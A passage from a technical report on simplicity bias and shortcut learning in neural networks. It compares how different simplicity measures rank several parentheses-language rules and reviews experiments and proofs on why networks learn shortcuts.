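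They attribute this to the models learning to predict every word, including those in the copied statements. In right-branching sentences, a verb's subject is usually close by, so attending to neighbouring words is enough. In centre-embedded sentences, clauses of different lengths can separate the two, so tracking sentence structure becomes more useful. The experiment provides stronger evidence for the effect of the data than for this explanation. It does rule out the possibility that models learn the main-clause rule only because some question in training contradicts the alternative.

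A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave similar results. Here the shortcut makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, so "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" wrongly becomes "My zebra behind the peacocks smile". When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most models did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences where the shortcut fails. When the share rose to 50%, most models succeeded on both kinds of sentence.

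Small changes to the copied statements had large effects on question formation. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made models much less likely to learn the main-clause rule. With 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded statements, the models consistently scored 0% on the OOD questions, as the first-auxiliary rule would. With only right-branching statements, they scored about 25%, which is close to guessing. Those models had learned neither rule, despite their perfect ID accuracy. A model that fails to learn the intended rule has therefore not necessarily learned the shortcut, and it may need some variety in the data before it applies even a simple shortcut generally.

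### Instability across seeds

With mixed data, the result also varied across seeds. Qin and colleagues measured OOD accuracy every 2,000 steps over 300,000 steps of training and averaged the absolute change between consecutive measurements. OOD accuracy settled in some runs and swung widely to the end in others, even though ID accuracy was stable in all of them. The final OOD score of an unstable run therefore depends partly on when training stops.

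Across the mixtures of copied statements, the stable runs ended near 0% or 100% accuracy on the OOD questions. When 10% of the copied statements were right-branching, stable runs appeared at both extremes, so the rule a model followed depended on the seed. On the original dataset, all the runs scored 0% on these questions when the training loss levelled off, and some began to follow the main-clause rule only later.

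A model can train stably without learning a general rule. Qin and colleagues varied the number of distinct sentence structures among centre-embedded statements while keeping the number of statements fixed. With fewer than five structures, training was stable but the models did not settle on either rule. A model that had seen only one structure in the copied statements applied the main-clause rule to similar sentences but performed near chance on very different ones. Training was unstable with five to twenty structures, and the models reliably learned the main-clause rule with at least fifty.

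### When the shortest fitting rule is wrong

The copying and grammar experiments concern what particular networks learn. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang and colleagues instead consider an idealised learner that always chooses the shortest rule that fits all the training data. Their two small examples, strings of 0s and 1s and graphs made of rings, show that this learner can choose a shortcut for different reasons.

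In the string example, a list of the two positive training strings, `01` and `0011`, can be shorter than a general rule that checks for a block of 0s followed by equally many 1s. But the list grows with the training set. If training covered all positive strings up to length 40, the list would have 20 entries and 420 symbols (own arithmetic), while the general rule would stay the same length. Covering more lengths therefore disfavors the list, much as more varied gaps disfavor the midpoint rule in the copying task.

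In the graph task, longer training examples do not rule out the shorter rule "True if the two marked points are connected". Marked points on the same ring are always opposite each other, so the rule fits every training example, however large the rings are. To rule it out, the training data would need a different kind of example, such as two neighbouring points on the same ring with the label False.

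Real networks may not find the shortest rule, so Yang and colleagues also planted shortcuts in the training data of six-layer transformers with about 10 million weights. The models evaluated nested arithmetic expressions by writing out every intermediate step and then the answer in one long text. In one version of the training data, the correct answer could always be predicted from whether it appeared at an even or odd position in this text. The model scored 100% on in-distribution expressions. When the pattern no longer held, it scored 9.7% and followed the position cue 90.3% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50% if the answers had two possible values, as the cue implies.

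In another version, the model could copy an intermediate result that always equalled the answer in training. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0% when the two differed. Across all six planted shortcuts, out-of-distribution accuracy was between 0.3% and 14.7%.

Yang and colleagues trained a second model on the same expressions but gave it only the subproblem it was solving. Its input did not include the planted cues, and it scored 99.7% in the position test and 87.3% in the copying test. Hiding the rest of the text removed the shortcut without adding examples that contradicted it, but the method requires knowing in advance which parts of the input the intended rule depends on.

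## What makes one rule simpler than another

Yang and colleagues' idealised learner always chooses the shortest rule that fits, so it needs a way to measure length. Researchers measure simplicity in several ways, which rank FIRST-SYMBOL, EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED differently. Some measures depend only on the rule, while others also depend on the inputs or on the network that computes it. The values for the three rules in this section are this report's own calculations.

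### Program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that computes it. In Python, if `s` is the string, FIRST-SYMBOL takes nine characters: `s[0]=="("`. EQUAL-COUNT takes 22: `2*s.count("(")==len(s)`. NESTED needs a longer program, for example one that goes through the string, updates the depth at each symbol and stops if the depth falls below zero.

The order of the last two rules depends on the language. In a language built around a command that deletes matched pairs of parentheses, NESTED is simpler than EQUAL-COUNT. NESTED only requires checking that nothing remains after the deletion, while EQUAL-COUNT requires comparing the remaining run of closing parentheses with the run of opening ones that follows it, as in `))(((`. By a standard theorem, changing the language changes the complexity of any rule by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length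 of a program that translates between the two languages. That amount hardly matters for rules that need very long programs, but it can easily exceed the difference between two one-line rules.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use substitutes. One is to list a rule's outputs on all possible inputs and measure how far the Lempel–Ziv (LZ) method, a relative of the one used in zip files, can compress the list. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) addresses the concern that an apparent preference for simple functions might be an artefact of LZ, arguing that LZ complexity correlates well with other measures, including the number of operations in a Boolean expression for the function. This correlation supports using LZ on large collections of functions, but the measures can still rank three particular functions differently.

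A rule can also be short and explain the data badly. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, therefore add the cost of the labels that a rule leaves unexplained:

description length = bits to state the rule + Σ −log₂ p(correct label),

where p is the probability that the rule assigns to each training label. In Li and colleagues' data, an opening parenthesis at the start means that the label is True with probability 2/3, and a closing one means that it is certainly False. Given the first symbol, each label therefore still costs about 0.69 bits on average, or some 138,000 bits for the 200,000 training strings. EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED leave nothing unexplained. FIRST-SYMBOL is the shortest of the three rules but gives by far the longest description of this training set, although the balance would be different with very little data.

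### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity of a rule at a string is the number of single-symbol changes that would change the rule's answer. Average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of a given length. A rule that reads only k positions has a sensitivity of at most k. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) calls such rules k-sparse. FIRST-SYMBOL is 1-sparse, and its sensitivity is exactly 1 at every string. Parity, which asks whether the number of 1s is odd, has the maximum sensitivity because changing any symbol changes the answer.

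For EQUAL-COUNT, take strings of length 20. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them, and 184,756 have equal counts. Changing any one symbol of an equal-count string makes the counts unequal, so each True string has 20 False neighbours and no True ones. Each of these neighbouring pairs adds 1 to the sensitivity of both its members. The average is therefore

2 × 20 × 184,756 / 1,048,576 ≈ 7.05.

The same argument works for NESTED, whose True strings also have equal counts. There are only 16,796 of them, so the average is about 0.64.

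By this measure NESTED is simpler than FIRST-SYMBOL, but only because it accepts so few strings (1.6%). Strings far from the accepted ones contribute nothing to the average. Nesting itself has no effect on the figure. A rule that accepted 16,796 equal-count strings chosen at random would also have an average sensitivity of 0.64, although stating that rule would probably require listing all the strings.

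Dividing average sensitivity by the variance of the output corrects for rarity. If True is +1 and False is −1, and a fraction p of strings are True, the variance is 4p(1 − p). The corrected values are 1 for FIRST-SYMBOL, about 12.1 for EQUAL-COUNT and about 10.2 for NESTED. Each is the average sensitivity when True and False strings have equal total weight. For any rule whose True strings are never neighbours, the corrected value at length 20 is 10/(1 − p), which cannot fall below 10. NESTED still has a slightly lower value than EQUAL-COUNT because its True strings are rarer, and the lottery rule would again have exactly the same value as NESTED.

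The choice of inputs affects average sensitivity as much as the correction does. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which reports that transformers trained on noisy inputs tend towards low-sensitivity functions, averages over uniformly random strings, as is usual. Li and colleagues' training data are not uniform, since half the strings are nested. Averaging over that distribution at length 20 gives 1 for the first-symbol rule, 12.1 for EQUAL-COUNT and 10.2 for NESTED, the same as the corrected values to one decimal place. On their OOD strings, which have equal counts but are badly ordered, the values are 1, 20 and 0. Changing any one symbol in these strings makes the counts unequal, so EQUAL-COUNT's answer changes from True to False while NESTED's stays False.

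### Polynomial degree

Let an opening parenthesis be +1 and a closing one −1. The product of several symbols is then their parity, which is +1 if the number of closing parentheses among them is even and −1 if it is odd. Any rule with two possible answers can be written as a weighted sum of such products. The degree of a product is the number of symbols in it, and one measure of a rule's complexity is the lowest nonzero degree of any product that correlates with the rule's answer.

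FIRST-SYMBOL depends on a single symbol, so its degree is 1. EQUAL-COUNT has degree 2. If all strings are equally likely, no single symbol correlates with the answer, because swapping every parenthesis for its opposite reverses each symbol but leaves the answer unchanged. Pairs of symbols do correlate with the answer. In an equal-count string of length 20, each symbol has 10 opposites and 9 matches among the other 19, so two given symbols differ slightly more often than they match.

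NESTED has degree 1 because every nested string begins with an opening parenthesis. The first symbol correlates weakly with NESTED on uniform strings of length 20, at about 0.13. On Li and colleagues' training data, its correlation with the label is about 0.58. EQUAL-COUNT gives the same labels as NESTED on those data, so its degree drops from 2 to 1. The first symbol correlates with EQUAL-COUNT there only because the training set leaves out every string that has equal counts but is not nested.

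A stricter version of the measure requires one polynomial to give the right answer on every string, positive for True and negative for False. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) calls such a rule a polynomial threshold function. FIRST-SYMBOL still has degree 1. EQUAL-COUNT has degree 2, since 1 − d(n)² is positive exactly when the final depth d(n) is zero. From length four upwards, NESTED no longer ties with FIRST-SYMBOL, because its degree is at least 2. Any degree-1 polynomial gives `(())` and `()()` the same total value as `((()` and `()))`, because the two pairs contain the same symbols at each position, but NESTED requires the first total to be positive and the second negative.

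### Cost for a particular architecture

A transformer has no built-in counter or loop, so a rule that is easy to write in Python may be hard for it to compute. One measure of a rule's simplicity is how many parts of the network it needs and how precisely training must set them.

FIRST-SYMBOL needs one attention head that reads one fixed position. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, set the weights of a transformer by hand for the equivalent rule on strings of 0s and 1s. If the first symbol's attention score leads all the others by c and there are n positions, the number that decides the answer is

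± ½ × e^c / (e^c + n − 1).

Its sign is always right, but its size shrinks as the string grows. With c = 3, the first symbol gets half the attention among 21 positions and a third among 41 (own arithmetic). Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained on this rule could fail on strings longer than those in training, and that multiplying the attention scores by log n solved the problem. So even this rule gets harder to apply to longer strings, because the first symbol needs a larger lead in attention score, though the required lead grows only slowly.

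EQUAL-COUNT needs an average, which one head can supply, and a test for zero. The test is harder than a majority vote, which Kozachinskiy and colleagues obtain from one layer and one head by checking whether the average exceeds a threshold. Equality fails on both sides of zero, so the network has to detect a peak. Chiang and Cholak's transformer for parity contains a suitable test in its feed-forward network:

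max(0, z − 1) − 2 max(0, z) + max(0, z + 1).

This equals 1 when z is 0 and 0 for every other whole number, so substituting the final depth for z gives EQUAL-COUNT. Attention, however, supplies only the depth divided by the number of positions. In the longest strings of Li and colleagues' experiment, the smallest imbalance is 2 symbols over 42 positions, so the network must distinguish an average of about 0.05 from 0.

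Checking NESTED requires the lowest running depth as well as the final depth. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer's answer depends only on a fixed number of weighted sums of the string's symbols, combined by the same formula at every length. FIRST-SYMBOL and EQUAL-COUNT each need one such sum. The lowest running depth is the minimum of a set of sums, one for each symbol in the string, and the usual construction uses a second layer to find it. None of the 90 one-layer networks in the parentheses experiment learned NESTED.

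Low average sensitivity does not make a rule easy for a transformer to learn. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that the average sensitivity of any function a one-layer transformer computes grows no faster than √n, apart from logarithmic factors. Parity has an average sensitivity of n, so one layer cannot compute it. The average sensitivity of EQUAL-COUNT rises from 7.05 at length 20 to about 10.0 at length 40, which is within the limit. For NESTED it falls from 0.64 to 0.48, so the theorem cannot explain why the one-layer networks failed to learn that rule.

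Each rule requires different computation in an LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time. If the LSTM already tracks depth for EQUAL-COUNT, NESTED needs only one more bit of memory. For FIRST-SYMBOL, the LSTM must preserve one bit across the entire string, whereas a transformer can attend to position 1 directly.

| Measure | FIRST-SYMBOL | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length in Python | shortest | middle | longest |
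| Average sensitivity, uniform strings of length 20 | 1 | 7.05 | 0.64 |
| The same, divided by the variance | 1 | 12.1 | 10.2 |
| Average sensitivity, OOD strings of length 20 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Lowest degree that correlates, uniform strings | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rounds of attention in known constructions | 1 | 1 | 2 |

FIRST-SYMBOL is the simplest rule, or tied for simplest, in four of the six rows, and NESTED is simpler than it in the other two. EQUAL-COUNT is simpler than NESTED in program length and rounds of attention, but NESTED is simpler in the other four rows.

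### Predictivity and availability

A network's choice also depends on how well each feature predicts the labels. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a given network can extract the feature from the input.

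Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could change a feature's availability without changing its predictivity. Each example starts as two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, which tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the class. This was always 90% for the core feature and never higher for the shortcut. Each number multiplies its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and the network's input is the sum of the two results. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied it by a larger factor. This scaling leaves the information in the data unchanged, and an ideal classifier could undo it, so any effect on the trained network comes from the network and its training.

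To see which feature a network used, they tested it on 900 combinations of the two numbers and compared its answers with the sign of each number. They did the same for the statistically optimal classifier, because some reliance on a correlated shortcut is reasonable. The shortcut bias is the difference between the two results, on a scale from −1 to 1.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the available feature. Linear models had little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

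The same happened with images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable cue. In photographs of birds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Removing parts of the background, or its colour, made them better at classifying birds in misleading surroundings.

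Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for the trade-off in a very wide network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the scaling factor and μ is the distance of each class average from zero, which rises with predictivity. A feature that is right 75% of the time has μ ≈ 0.67, and one that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28. The network would be more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature's scale were more than about 1.9 times as large (own arithmetic). The derivation assumes very little variation within each class and approximates the network's response, so the direction of the trade-off is more reliable than the exact threshold.

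In Li and colleagues' data, EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED both have a predictivity of 100%, so predictivity cannot explain why a network learns one instead of the other. A difference in availability might, since availability depends on the architecture. The formula explains the results for FIRST-SYMBOL, which has a predictivity of 75%, less well. A feature with 100% predictivity would have an infinite μ, so no finite advantage in availability could make up for FIRST-SYMBOL's lower predictivity. That agrees with the networks' ID accuracy but does not explain why some of them followed FIRST-SYMBOL on the OOD strings.

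A later test extends the idea to data in which nobody has set availability by hand. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel, a table K that records how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For a labelling g of the inputs with +1 and −1, they define

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖).

A labelling g has high availability if training on one input also tends to push the outputs for other inputs towards their labels in g. A network learns such a labelling quickly. In two sets of photographs, one of birds and one of celebrities, the shortcut labels matched the true labels imperfectly but had higher availability. In a test on handwritten digits, enlarging a corner patch that hinted at the label made the shortcut more available, in line with the circle and square experiment.

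This supports Hermann and colleagues' main result, with two reservations. First, Lim and colleagues found the shortcut labels for the photographs by inspecting the trained networks' predictions, so the match between those predictions and the labels is to be expected. The kernel also favoured these labels, and that is the independent evidence. Second, Lim and colleagues report that availability can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the true labels.

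Hermann and colleagues proved that linear networks have no availability bias if variation within classes is very small. But Lim and colleagues show that with realistic variation, a linear network can still rely heavily on a shortcut if most training examples share it. Their result is about the share of examples that contain a feature, while Hermann and colleagues' is about the feature's scale.

### The objection that "simple" is circular

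If "simple" means "what networks tend to learn", the claim that networks prefer simple rules is true by definition and explains nothing. Li and colleagues come close to this circular reasoning. They found that weight decay favoured different rules at different depths, and concluded that "which rule is simplest depends on hyperparameters". That conclusion follows only if weight decay always favours the simplest rule. Without a separate measure of simplicity, the same results could equally mean that weight decay sometimes favours a more complex one.

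The difficulty also affects experiments on features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature, and so relied on partly artificial datasets whose features are fairly obvious, such as coloured digits. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) makes a related criticism, that measures based on trained models' accuracy with spurious and reliable features need carefully controlled datasets. Measures based on sensitivity depend much less on performance.

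Program length, average sensitivity and polynomial degree avoid the circularity completely, because anyone can calculate or estimate them from the rule without training a network. The number of attention rounds in a known construction also avoids it, though another construction might need fewer. The scaling factor in Hermann and colleagues' experiments avoids it too, because they set it before training.

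Other measures require only an untrained network. *SimBa* (2024) scores an architecture by randomly initialising it many times and averaging 1/c, where c is the complexity of the function each initialisation computes. This still requires a separate definition of c, and it predicts the result of training only to the extent that complexity before training correlates with complexity after it, for which *SimBa* cites several empirical studies. A feature's availability can also be measured before training. Hermann and colleagues summarise earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen, which found that when two features were equally predictive, networks usually favoured the one that was easier to decode linearly from the untrained network.

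Marty and colleagues' measure is a harder case. They estimate the length of a rule by prequential coding, which adds up a network's prediction errors, in bits, as it learns from successive examples. They also note that the length depends on the learner, whose built-in assumptions can make some rules shorter. A rule then counts as short because a network learns it quickly, which again seems circular. But they estimate the lengths of the competing rules before checking which one a network adopts when its training data support several, so a prediction based on those lengths could turn out wrong.

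A measure of simplicity that isn't circular can still be chosen to suit the results. Most of Li and colleagues' one-layer networks learned EQUAL-COUNT, which is the simpler rule by program length, while the two-layer networks tended towards NESTED, which is simpler by average sensitivity. Someone who picked the measure afterwards could call either outcome a preference for simplicity. To test for such a preference, researchers need to fix the measure and the distribution of inputs before looking at what the networks have learned.

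## Why training favours the simple rule

The claim that networks favour simple functions can mean that they learn simple functions before more complex ones, or that the function they have at the end of training is simple compared with the others that fit the data. Either can be true without the other. A network may begin with a crude rule and later replace it completely, or it may reach a simple rule only after memorising many examples.

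FIRST-SYMBOL alone cannot explain the networks' training accuracy, so a preference for simplicity at the end of training could only lead to a larger function that uses the first symbol, such as "equal counts and first symbol `(`". But early in training, the rule's 75% accuracy is much better than guessing, so the heuristic more likely comes from the order in which the networks learn.

### The share of parameter space

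One explanation for which function a network learns hardly depends on how training works. Many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. If training finds a setting that fits the data without regard to which function it computes, it will usually arrive at a function with many settings.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured these shares for functions that turn seven bits into one. There are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. Earlier work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, on which this study builds, found that P(f) falls exponentially as the function becomes more complex:

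P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the Lempel–Ziv complexity of the function's outputs and a and b are constants.

If someone draws random weights repeatedly until the network fits a training set, the chance of ending on any function that fits is proportional to its P(f), and the chance of ending on one that makes a training error is zero. In the example with strings of four parentheses, the relative chances of the sixteen functions that fit the training strings would depend only on P(f). FIRST-SYMBOL does not fit those strings, so its chance is zero.

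The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so simple functions are rare, and a network needs a strong bias towards them just to offset the number of complex ones. If P(f), the probability that a random network computes a function f of complexity K, shrinks as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and the network's function is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

Mingard and colleagues tested what happens when the bias towards simple functions is too weak to offset the greater number of complex ones. They used ten-layer networks whose units apply the tanh function, because their bias weakens as the random starting weights become more spread out. They compared a spread of 1 with a spread of 8. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the number of complex ones.

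Both kinds of network then trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit these 64 examples, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. In the tests on individual targets, networks whose starting weights had a spread of 1 usually found functions simpler than the target, while those with a spread of 8 usually found more complex ones. The second group made many more errors when the target was simple, and both groups did badly when it was very complex. Since the networks differed only in this spread, the experiment is better evidence that the bias affects generalisation than earlier studies that could not vary the bias.

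Networks aren't trained by random sampling, but Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, across many datasets and architectures, in which ordinary training and random sampling were roughly equally likely to reach a given function. They found the same for their own networks. However, they recorded each function when the training error first reached zero, and further training could still change it.

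### Interactions among few tokens come first

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on the order in which transformers learn patterns. They classify patterns in text by how many tokens must be considered together. A two-token interaction is a dependency between a pair of tokens, and a three-token interaction is a dependency among three tokens that no combination of pairwise dependencies can reproduce.

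Researchers trained a transformer with four attention layers to fill in missing tokens in Wikipedia text. During training, they tested it on modified versions of the text, called clones, each of which preserved interactions only up to a certain number of tokens. For about the first 20 passes through the data, the model's prediction error was similar on all the clones. After about 60 passes, the error stopped falling on clones that preserved only interactions among a few tokens, but it kept falling on clones that preserved interactions among more tokens. By then, the model had learned what it could from small groups of tokens and was still learning from larger ones.

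To find out why, Rende and colleagues studied a simplified transformer whose attention weights do not depend on the input and which squares values between layers. With n layers, it can represent interactions among up to 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, so three layers can handle up to five. They trained a three-layer version on data with four-token interactions. The loss levelled off at the lowest value possible with two-token interactions, then at the lowest possible with three-token interactions, and finally fell to the lowest value possible overall. The weights changed in order from the last layer to the first.

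This order follows from the gradients. In a two-layer version, the last layer receives the first layer's squared output. It also receives the input tokens through a skip connection, which bypasses the first layer. The update to a last-layer weight includes the correlation between an input token and the missing token, so this weight can grow from zero. The update to a first-layer weight is multiplied by a last-layer weight and by other first-layer weights. If all the weights start at zero, the first layer never changes. If they start small, it changes very slowly until the last layer's weights have grown.

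In the model used for the derivation, simple interactions are learned first because they depend on fewer small weights multiplied together. This model is much simpler than a real transformer, but the experiment on Wikipedia text shows the same general order.

### How an early feature slows the next one

Learning one feature early can hinder the learning of others, an effect known as gradient starvation. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the network's score multiplied by the correct label, coded as +1 or −1. A large positive z means a confident correct answer. The strength with which an example pushes on the weights is proportional to

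1 / (1 + e^z).

This is 0.5 when the network is undecided, 0.12 at z = 2 and 0.007 at z = 5. If one feature has raised z to 5 on every training example, any other feature receives about 1/75 of the push it would have had at the start (own arithmetic). The push never reaches zero, so the network may still learn the other feature, but slowly.

Gradient starvation connects the two meanings of simplicity bias. If the first feature a network learns fits all the training data, little gradient remains for learning others, so the trained network still relies largely on that first feature.

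Shah and colleagues designed a dataset in 2020 that allows a direct test, and *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) uses it in a new experiment. Each image has a handwritten digit in its top half and a photograph in its bottom half. There are ten digits and ten kinds of photograph, and in the training images each digit always appears with its own kind, for example a 1 with a car. The label is the kind of photograph, and in training either half is enough to predict it perfectly. In the test images, the two halves are paired at random.

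Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a ResNet-18 on these images for 256 passes. At intervals, they trained a linear classifier to identify the kind of photograph from the network's last-layer outputs on test images. The classifier's accuracy peaked at about 45%, whereas networks trained in the same way on the photographs alone reached around 90%. With the digits as the labels, accuracy was around 99%. Guessing would give 10%, so the network had learned something about the photographs, but much less than it could have.

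Longer training did not help. Between passes 64 and 256, accuracy for photographs fell by about 8 percentage points when a mild penalty limited the linear classifier's weights. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights. The information about the photographs may have become faint compared with that about the digits, without disappearing. Tsoy and Konstantinov also saw a preference for the digits when they used ordinary starting weights and when digits and photographs matched imperfectly in training.

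Gradient starvation would produce these results, but the experiment does not isolate it as the cause. The experiment also used a shortcut that fits every training example. FIRST-SYMBOL does not fit them all, so some of the error signal remains after a model learns it.

### A proof for two-layer networks

Most earlier proofs of simplicity bias assumed that a single linear boundary could separate the two classes. Tsoy and Konstantinov removed this assumption for networks with one hidden layer, very small starting weights and training in infinitely small steps. Such a network's score is

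f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ φ(vⱼ · x),

where neuron j responds to inputs in the direction vⱼ and uⱼ is the weight of its response. The function φ is a slightly smoothed version of ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

At the start, all the scores are close to zero and every example pushes with a strength of 0.5. The growth of a neuron then depends almost entirely on

G(v) = (1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ φ(v · xᵢ),

where n is the number of examples and yᵢ is the label of example i, +1 or −1. G measures how well the neuron's response matches the labels. The neurons barely affect one another at this stage. Those that turn towards a direction where G is most strongly positive or negative grow fastest, and the rest soon become negligible by comparison. These directions depend only on the data, so adding neurons to the network does not add new ones.

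In the next stage, the leading neurons grow to normal size and hardly change direction. A network with thousands of neurons then behaves like one with a few. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that both stages occur for general datasets, under mild technical conditions.

The result for the end of training applies only to examples that cluster around four points on two perpendicular axes. The two clusters on one axis are True and the two on the other are False, so no linear boundary separates the classes. On this data, the network converges to a solution that uses only the four cluster directions and loses all the others in its random starting weights.

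This last step assumes that a network of four neurons converges to a particular balanced solution. Tsoy and Konstantinov support the assumption with partial proofs and simulations. In a further test with 4,096 neurons, nearly all lined up with the four directions, and the few exceptions had smaller weights.

"Simple" here means that the network uses few distinct directions, which is different from having a short program or low average sensitivity. The proof therefore does not establish which of two rules a network would learn if both used equally few directions.

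Very long training on the logistic loss also favours small weights. Once a network of this kind classifies everything correctly and its loss is low enough, its weights approach a direction that meets the standard mathematical conditions for the problem of making the weights as small as possible while keeping every z at 1 or more. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects the smallest possible weights to program length, and cites a result by Jacot (2025) that similarly relates weight size to the size of a logical circuit. Together, these results suggest why the final function might have a short description. But a solution can meet the conditions without having the smallest possible weights, so a theorem about the smallest weights does not guarantee that training finds the shortest program.

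### The first signal in the parentheses data

We derived the calculations in this part ourselves from Li and colleagues' description of their data. We code True and `(` as +1 and False and `)` as −1, and use strings of length 20. Let cᵢ be the average of the label times the symbol at position i. If a linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero, its first training step changes each weight in proportion to the corresponding cᵢ.

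The False strings contribute nothing to cᵢ because their symmetry makes the average symbol at each position zero. Half of the strings are True, so cᵢ is half the average symbol at position i among nested strings.

Every nested string begins with `(`, so c₁ = 0.5. (The correlation of 0.58 given earlier for the first symbol is the same relationship on Pearson's scale, which also adjusts for the uneven split between opening and closing symbols.) For the second position, note that a nested string of k pairs that begins with `()` can continue with any nested string of k − 1 pairs. The share of such strings is the ratio of two Catalan numbers,

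Cat(k − 1) / Cat(k) = (k + 1) / (4k − 2),

which is 11/38 for ten pairs. The average second symbol is therefore 1 − 2 × 11/38 ≈ 0.42, and c₂ ≈ 0.21. Counting nested strings in the same way gives the other positions.

| Position in a string of length 20 | Average of label × symbol |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.21 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.13 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.07 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.04 |
| 10 and 11 | 0 |
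| 12 to 20 | the same values in reverse order, with a minus sign |

The count difference, which is the sum of all the symbols, has no such relationship with the label. It is always zero for True strings and averages zero for False ones, because surpluses of opening and closing parentheses are equally common among them. A network can use the count difference only after removing its sign, for example by squaring it, and the square depends on pairs of symbols.

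A learner that follows the first linear signal therefore finds the first-symbol rule before the counting rule. Rende and colleagues' finding that interactions among fewer tokens are learned first suggests the same result. If the label is treated as another token, the first-symbol signal is an interaction between two tokens, while EQUAL-COUNT requires interactions among the label and two symbols.

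The last symbol is as informative as the first, with the opposite sign, because every nested string ends in `)`. One conjecture is that the networks followed the first symbol because string length varies. No single length accounts for more than about a quarter of the True strings, so the last symbol's signal is spread over many positions, much as the midpoint rule's signal is in the copying task.

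The other positions also carry linear signals. A classifier could multiply each symbol by its value in the table and add up the results. Every nested string of length 20 would then score at least 1, while the False strings would average 0. With the threshold just below 1, this classifier labels about 93% of the ID strings correctly and rejects about 94% of the OOD strings. A network that used all the linear signals would therefore behave more like NESTED than like FIRST-SYMBOL on the OOD test. When lengths vary, though, only the positions near the start keep the same role from string to string, which would make the classifier less accurate and leave the first symbol as its most dependable input.

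Li and colleagues observed that their networks tended to reject out-of-distribution strings at the start of training. They suggest this is because the False training strings are much more diverse than the True ones. A weighted vote of this kind would have a similar effect.

The derivation shows which signals the data contain, but not how fast a transformer learns them. An untrained attention head weights all positions almost equally, so its output is close to the average symbol, which is the count difference divided by the length. The network must learn to attend unevenly before it can use the first symbol.

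Suppose it does, and that it learns the first symbol before it can count. Its best prediction is then a two-thirds chance of True for strings that begin with `(` and almost no chance for strings that begin with `)`. The remaining updates to the weights are as follows.

| Training strings | Share of the data | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 1/3 |
| False, beginning with `(` | 25% | 2/3 |
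| False, beginning with `)` | 25% | close to 0 |

From this point on, almost everything the network learns comes from strings that begin with `(`, and comparing the counts is enough to classify those correctly. If the network adds a count check and keeps what it has learned about the first symbol, it computes "equal counts and first symbol `(`", which matches FIRST-SYMBOL on every OOD string.

This may explain the behaviour of the 18 networks, but it isn't based on observations of their training. It cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the one-layer networks ended up using EQUAL-COUNT. Li and colleagues plot OOD accuracy only once ID accuracy has reached 99%, so their training histories don't show whether these networks learned to use the first symbol before they learned to count.

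### Sensitivity in transformers and LSTMs

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues tested transformers for simplicity bias in both senses. Their measure was average sensitivity divided by the length of the string, which is the probability that changing one random symbol changes the answer. This probability is close to 0.5 for a function chosen at random from all possible ones.

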